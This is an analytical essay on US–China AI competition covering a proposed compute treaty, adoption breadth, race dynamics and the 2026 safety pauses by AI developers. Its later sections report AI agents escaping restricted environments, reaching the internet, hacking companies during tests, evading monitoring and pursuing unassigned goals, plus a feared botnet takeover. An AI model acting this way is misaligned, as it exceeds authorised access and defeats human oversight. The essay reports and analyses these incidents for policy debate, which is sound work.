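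Another objection is that the treaty would leave most AI chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start a forbidden training run almost immediately. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could continue using existing models, and would rely on inspections and the threat of intervention to deter cheating. As a last resort, intervention could include disrupting another country's AI project, which, like any sabotage, risks escalation.

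Critics also fear that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and concentrate computing in monitored sites. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. Their argument assumes that superintelligence is close and that a treaty could prevent it. Someone who doubts either assumption has good reason to think the surveillance would do more harm than good.

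The draft's technical case has probably weakened since 2025. Its calculations assume that efficiency triples each year. If it instead grew 16 to 60 times, as Scher separately estimates, the draft's limits would become obsolete much sooner unless the research ban worked almost perfectly.

### Who gains from a freeze?

Huntington observed that states tend to propose a freeze when they are ahead. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped Japan's battleship tonnage at three-fifths of the American limit, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

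An AI freeze could favour either the United States or China, depending on what it covered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead in models, since Chinese developers have already trained models above its compute limit. But the United States would keep about 16 times as much computing power as China for running the permitted models. Each government could therefore think the treaty favoured the other, with Washington focusing on the lost lead in models and Beijing on an American lead in computing power that the treaty would make permanent.

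Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so the United States has little to gain by pausing alone. With such a short lead, it would also give up less by pausing together with China than a country many years ahead would. But China has less reason to accept permanent second place under this bargain when it might soon catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, similarly says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

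### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit anything that inspectors could count. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to refer to artificial intelligence.

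InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the announcement left out when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover and what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, and Kyle Chan suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

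A threshold based on harm would last longer than a limit on compute, because it would not depend on the technology that caused the harm. An accident that shuts a hospital is just as serious if the model that caused it took a tenth of the compute to train. A warning after an accident would not prevent it, but could stop the other government from mistaking the accident for an attack.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help the two governments set a limit on capabilities, if they ever wanted one. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

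The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the United States had tightened its restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

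VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. Like the incident channel, it would not become obsolete when a better model came out. But inspectors, who can count chips, have no comparable way to check whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

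## Does wide adoption matter more than having the best model?

A country gains little from an AI model until its companies, public services and armed forces use it. Chinese developers match American models after about half a year, but companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Adoption breadth, meaning how widely and deeply an economy or armed force uses a technology, may therefore matter more to national power than having the best model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues for this view from the history of industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

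### How a technology spreads through an economy

A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity, has uses in most industries, keeps improving and makes other inventions more useful. Ding argues that such a technology shifts economic power towards the country that adopts it most widely, even if it was invented elsewhere. The shift takes decades. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024), a review of Ding's book, notes that British productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny.

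Ding's explanation rests mainly on skills. A factory owner who buys an electric motor needs someone who can install it, rearrange the machines around it and repair it. An economy with thousands of factories needs thousands of such people, and a few brilliant inventors cannot replace them. Ding calls the education and training that produce these workers "skill infrastructure". In the first industrial revolution it included mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures, and in the third, computer science degrees.

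Standards make these skills more useful, because engineers who use common methods and interchangeable parts can repeat in one factory what worked in another. Links between researchers and users also help. British trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, according to *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding.

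During the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany had outstanding chemists and made many of the breakthroughs in the chemical industry. But American manufacturers applied basic chemical processes more widely than German ones did, and they spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. The United States became the productivity leader. Ding tells a similar story about the 1980s, when Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics but American businesses made wider use of computers.

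### The leading-sector view and Ding's critics

The older theory holds that a country becomes dominant by nearly monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing industries. The monopoly brings large profits, which the country can turn into wider economic and military power. On this theory, the country with the best AI model developers and chip designers has the advantage.

One critic, David Kang, thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was too small. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total output reached 71 per cent. These figures cannot have been measured the same way, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half as many people each producing 85 per cent as much would make only about 43 per cent of American output. The 71 per cent probably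 uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was strong. Ding's reply therefore doesn't answer Kang's objection. Limited use of computers may explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up, but Japan would probably have remained the smaller power even if it had used them more.

Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Ding points to a method that counts how many different fields of patents mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want the theory to specify which training systems work before anyone knows which country succeeded. Ding accepts that it does not. This is a serious omission, because the theory is hard to test if we can identify good training systems only by their results.

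Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample, although Ding adds a statistical comparison of how computers spread across a larger group of countries. He claims less than some summaries of the book suggest. In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said the book does not offer an overall explanation of Britain's rise. He asks how technology would have made Britain an economic leader if technology was the main cause.

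### Why short leads favour the adopter

Suppose AI raises productivity by 30 per cent on the work it is used for, and firms in the leading country use it for 10 per cent of their work. Total output rises by about 3 per cent. Firms in a rival country have an older model that raises productivity by only 25 per cent, but they use it for 20 per cent of their work, so output there rises by about 5 per cent. To match that without wider use, the leading country would need a model that raised productivity by 50 per cent.

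A lead of a few years might produce such a model, but a six-month lead probably would not. If a technology takes 20 years to spread, a country also loses little by getting each improvement six months late. AI may spread faster than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that Americans have adopted general-purpose AI faster than they did the internet.

For routine work, the best model may add almost nothing. A Bloomberg Businessweek report in El Financiero describes a test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, apart from some design faults. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Low prices were not limited to Chinese models, since OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35.

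Short leads also weaken the leading-sector argument, because a developer cannot charge monopoly prices for long if rivals sell something similar within months. But OpenAI and Anthropic still earn far more than their Chinese rivals, so the United States may get some of the benefits of a leading sector even though each model's advantage is brief.

### When a small edge is worth more

Wide use matters less in activities where a few people with the best model can achieve a great deal. Hacking is the clearest example. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in one of the British government's tests, and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the attack 19 per cent of the time. Raising accuracy on each step to 98 per cent raises the completion rate to 52 per cent. The number of people who use either model for other work doesn't affect these rates.

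The attacker with the weaker model could try again. Four independent attempts would give it a 58 per cent chance of at least one success, so cheap and plentiful computing can make up for a worse model. Trying again helps less if the first failure alerts the defender.

AI research could be another exception. If having the best model speeds up a laboratory's own research, so that its lead compounds, heavy use inside that laboratory might matter more than modest use by a million firms.

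Ding's timetable may not fit AI either. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different because it can replace workers quickly and might drive its own adoption. In 1900, people had to redesign a factory's production line to make use of electric motors, but an AI agent might eventually connect itself to a company's records and rewrite the software around it. A shortage of trained people would then slow adoption much less. So far, adoption by businesses looks more like the slow spread that Ding describes.

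### How widely American firms use AI

The United States Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses collected from November 2025, when about 18 per cent of firms used AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 22 per cent by the end of July 2026. Firms expected it to rise another 3 points over the following six months. Such expectations have recently been fairly accurate. According to the trade site TechInformed, just over 20 per cent of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did.

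The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. The rise since November is not a result of this change, which came at the start of that period, but older figures are not comparable. Up to May, use had grown only among firms with at least 20 employees. Use was 40 per cent in the information sector and 14 per cent in retail.

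Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that 41 per cent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. The Japanese site @IT summarises a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 78 per cent of American firms used some form of AI, compared with 71 per cent in Britain, 65 per cent in Germany and 59 per cent in Australia.

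Part of the difference comes from firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95 per cent of American firms but only about 27 per cent of employment, according to TechInformed, so an average that counts every firm equally mostly describes small ones. But weighting the Census results by employment raises the figure only to 32 per cent, according to the Census working paper. The rest of the gap must come from the questions and from who answers them. Only about 10 per cent of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted replied.

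Use is also shallow. Most AI-using firms in the Census survey apply it in three business functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing and seldom in production or distribution. Tran notes that about half of them did not appear to use it for any of the tasks the bureau listed. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, in which 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. These businesses are not typical, but even in such an enthusiastic group, far more have tried AI than have reorganised around it.

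### Has adoption raised productivity?

In the four-country survey, 89 per cent of firms said AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. The average effect was a 0.29 per cent gain in sales per employee. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.3 per cent, but 60 per cent of firms expected no effect.

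Some American evidence is more encouraging. TechInformed describes a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that finds productivity gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* finds that firms in its region are using AI to produce more with the staff they have.

Weak results so far do not refute Ding's theory, because it predicts a long delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity. Even years of disappointing figures could be consistent with it. None of these surveys covers Chinese firms, so they cannot show which country is getting more out of AI.

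### China's targets and results

In August 2025 China's State Council issued a guideline for its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through six key sectors. The council expects the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of intelligent devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the plan gives no method for measuring this rate. A later plan for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, promises to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, but these would provide little evidence of AI use among ordinary manufacturers. Qian argues that Americans often mistake such Chinese ambitions for achievements.

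The best-documented progress is in individual use. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that more than half of China's population used generative AI by June 2026. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) gives 602 million users six months earlier. About three-quarters of users use it to answer questions, which is little evidence of how companies work.

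The most striking figure for companies is harder to trust. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026), a commercial newsletter, reports that the share of industrial firms using AI rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025. The figures come from the market research firm IDC, and Chinese officials cited the 2025 figure in August of that year, so it cannot cover all of 2025. Such a fast rise could partly reflect a change in what IDC counted.

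| What the figure counts | Country | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | United States | 22% (July 2026) | Survey result |
| Working-age adults who use generative AI | United States | 54.6% (late 2025) | Survey result |
| People of all ages who use generative AI | China | Over 50% (June 2026) | Official estimate |
| Industrial firms that use AI | China | 47.5% (2025) | Industry estimate |
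| "Penetration" of AI agents and intelligent devices | China | Over 70% by 2027 | Target |

China Innovation Watch concludes that the United States led China in AI adoption among individuals at the end of 2025, by 54.6 to 42.8 per cent. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the American one covers only working-age adults, while the Chinese one is 602 million users as a share of the whole population of 1.4 billion, including children and pensioners. Among working-age adults, China's rate would be higher, and the American lead would shrink and might disappear.

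International comparisons do not settle whether wide adoption matters more than having the best model. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which uses data from Microsoft's products, ranked the United States 23rd in the world, with 26.3 per cent of working-age people using AI, though its data for China are incomplete. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest rates, at about 59 per cent each. Neither is close to becoming a great power, so wide use helps a country's standing only when combined with a large economy.

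### Chinese models abroad

Many foreign developers have adopted Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, Chinese models overtook American ones in usage in June 2026, and the Chinese share exceeded 60 per cent in July. Chinese models account for 41.4 per cent of generative-model downloads on Hugging Face, about five percentage points more than American ones. By September the top six models on one global usage ranking were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

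These figures exaggerate China's share of the whole market because many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy directly from them and never appear on OpenRouter. Outside China, consumers download ChatGPT more often than all its American competitors combined, and Chinese apps are further behind.

Price explains much of the success of Chinese models. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. It kept Anthropic's models for tasks that customers were waiting on. Airbnb and DoorDash have also adopted Chinese models.

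On Ding's theory, the American economy benefits most in these cases because American firms are using the technology. Polsia runs its model on servers in the United States, and MiniMax cannot take the weights back. On the leading-sector view, the benefit would come from profits, but there are few. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence sees no clear path to profit for any Chinese AI laboratory at present. China could still gain influence if foreign companies built their products around its models and came to depend on the next release. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether reliance on foreign platforms limits what a country gains from adopting a technology.

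### How quickly can armed forces absorb AI?

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces more broadly, and after a longer delay, than the weapons that theories of military innovation usually cover, such as aircraft carriers or nuclear bombs. Its main case is electricity. Some of the effect is indirect, because a technology that makes the civilian economy more productive also helps it to equip and supply an army. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow the same pattern.

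Copying a finished AI model takes almost no time, but an armed force still has to test it, buy it, connect it to existing equipment and train people to use it. If this took three years, the model would be gone before the units were ready, because developers have been withdrawing models after one to two years. An armed force can reduce the problem by buying systems that accept new models, or by using open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw. But a new model may behave differently, so the force would have to repeat some of the testing and training.

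Under these conditions, faster adoption can outweigh a better model. If the leading country needs three years to bring a model into service and a rival six months behind needs only two, the rival will field the same capability six months earlier. But small teams that already do most of their work on computers, such as hackers or intelligence analysts, could switch to a new model within days, so even a lead of a few weeks might be useful to them.

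## Does constant turnover leave less room for safety?

A developer that expects to lose first place within weeks has a reason to rush its next model, and testing less saves time. Short leads could therefore shrink its safety margin, meaning the time and effort it spends on testing and safeguards beyond what release requires. But a developer that can regain first place within a few months also loses less by waiting.

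### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which takes a random value between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest value of

c − s

wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

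Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20 per cent chance of success to letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.3, where the follower could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. If e were 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6. The follower would then have to reduce its safety to 0.3 to win, and a 30 per cent chance of its own success would be no better for it than a 60 per cent chance of a rival's success worth 0.5. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the winner takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

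The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a case where µ is 2. At that value, capability can vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
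| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams raise the risk in this example because a team's precautions protect it only if it wins. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by being careless. Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has to cut corners on safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut corners to stay ahead.

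One exception is that adding teams makes the race safer when capability matters much more than caution and teams know only their own strength, because the winner is more likely to be strong enough to need no shortcuts. The model also ignores disasters caused by anyone except the winner, and its percentages follow from assumptions that nobody has measured. But public leaderboards bring AI closer to the bottom row of the table, at least for released models.

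### What changes when the race repeats

The model has one race and one prize. Real developers lose first place and often win it back, so losing one round matters much less to them. In the model, this corresponds to a lower e. With five teams that know everyone's capability, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 reduces the risk from 67 to 12 per cent.

But then another race begins, so the winner can never stop hurrying. If the teams drew new capabilities each time, nine races, each with a 12 per cent risk, would carry a total risk of 67 per cent, the same as the single decisive race.

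The actual risk of a serious accident from one release is unknown and presumably far lower than 12 per cent. If it is p, and releases are independent, the chance of at least one accident in k releases is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the risk per release, p, is 0.5 per cent, a company that makes four releases a year faces an annual risk of about 2 per cent, and one that makes 12 faces about 5.8 per cent. Five companies with 12 releases each would have a combined risk of 26 per cent. To make 12 releases a year with the same annual risk as four, a company would have to cut the risk per release to about 0.17 per cent.

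Small updates probably add less risk than new flagships, and frequent releases may help developers find problems while models are still fairly weak. But counting releases leaves out accidents that happen before a release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an evaluation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases from 2026, including one in which Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Delaying a release does not prevent such accidents if the company keeps training and testing at full speed.

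### Shorter tests and conditional promises

The clearest report of shrinking time for safety testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain some of the reduction, but automation helps less with problems that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

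OpenAI also made some of its rules depend on its rivals. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. The April 2025 version let the company adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the adjustments, but a less careful developer can still influence OpenAI's standards.

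Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent set of rules. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be no safer. The leader in the race model makes the same calculation. The pledge is weakest when leads are short, because a company a few weeks ahead can nearly always say that its lead is not significant.

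### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless slowed down several times later that year. The August entries in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The other entries draw on The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, KTVU (for GPT-6.1 Astra), and Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

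| 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
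| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI began the September pause after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said that none of the routes was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October.

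Even 11 days can produce useful repairs, but outsiders need longer to check them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

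Most of these pauses followed accidents or bad test results, so they show that companies will stop when something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence that companies keep a wide safety margin in normal times. Anthropic's November delay is the exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted it and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. According to Rojas, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing its models. It took these steps nine months after giving up its promise to pause, so its written policy had been a poor guide to its behaviour.

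No rival clearly gained much from the summer pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run, and Astra scored higher on the ECI than any earlier public model. In September, OpenAI launched Sol and Luna two days after its training pause began. Companies can release finished models while training is paused, so a pause may not affect their releases until months later.

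Google may have benefited in the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google must have started work on at least some of these models before the September pause, so they might have come out on the same dates anyway.

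Anthropic is taking a bigger risk, since its six-week delay is nearly as long as a typical top model stays in first place. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that smaller-scale work will let the company recover some of the lost time but, in Amodei's view, far from all of it. He also said he might extend the delay. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed 11 days earlier, were up about 11 per cent during trading on the day of the announcement, though they may have risen for other reasons.

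### Can a lead be spent on slowing down?

A developer with a six-month lead could in principle use it to make its models safer and still finish first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for something like this across the whole industry, for two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents can pursue a goal that nobody gave them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

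He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone effectively. Researchers can learn much more from current models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he sees for the extra time: running training and monitoring more carefully, improving alignment, studying what happens inside models, and testing them better. He favours checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before taking it further.

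Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. He accepts that the second step is limited on its own. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

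If the follower's pace does not change, that limit equals the leader's head start, however the leader spreads out its slowdown. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halves its speed. The follower draws level after 12 months, in which the leader has made six months' progress, so the leader has gained six months for safety work. If the leader stops completely instead, the follower draws level after six months, and the gain is the same.

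Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months, according to Profile. On his numbers, democratic countries probably cannot gain the time he wants without a longer lead or China's cooperation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to lengthen the lead through limits on chips and measures against distillation.

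The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a follower that relies on copying also slows down when the leader does. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives another reason for optimism, which is that hurrying also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. This is plausible, though OpenAI might have had some of those setbacks at any speed.

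Parrack's second reason is that America's real advantage is in computing power, which he puts at nine times China's (80,000 Hours estimates 16 times). A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's pace with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. But matching the pace of a rival's own research does not preserve a lead if the rival also copies the leader's work. Parrack acknowledges this danger and argues that companies should use some of the time to protect their secrets, because the lead is largely illusory without that protection.

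### A speed limit and a race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes laws including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has adopted a small version of this limit and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model in research on future models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each generation had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. A legal minimum would also assure each company that its American rivals have to wait too, which a voluntary promise cannot do.

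Amodei also disputes the idea that competition always reduces safety. He describes a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and others copy their practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, and he has a business to promote, but the mechanism could work wherever staff or customers can see which company is more careful.

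Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current safety practices inadequate, and points out that a company can set a good example without being in the lead. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example is less powerful from second place.

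### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian, replying to Amodei in December 2026, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Several had told her that tighter export controls would make the country more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer seems to be that a larger lead is always better. One way to enlarge the lead is to develop American AI faster, including by letting it improve itself, which is what Amodei wants to slow down.

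Qian attributes this mainly to anxiety. American officials and commentators worry about Chinese advantages that would make little difference over the period of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but extra power cannot make up for missing chips. Some people fear that Chinese researchers are returning home, although most of those at American institutions stay. Qian argues that treating every such worry as a reason to get further ahead first can indefinitely block any regulation of the pace of AI development.

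Her argument explains why a longer lead might not bring more caution, but it does not prove that no lead could be enough. A government could commit in advance to slowing down by, say, half of whatever lead independent tests found, but the political obstacles are large. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that in September Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that such claims leave out which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, it would be unsafe to assume that the United States could still control it.

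In the race model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its rivals' enmity, so halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Amodei's plan for the period before an agreement with China relies mostly on a larger lead, but the measures that would produce that lead may also increase enmity. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.
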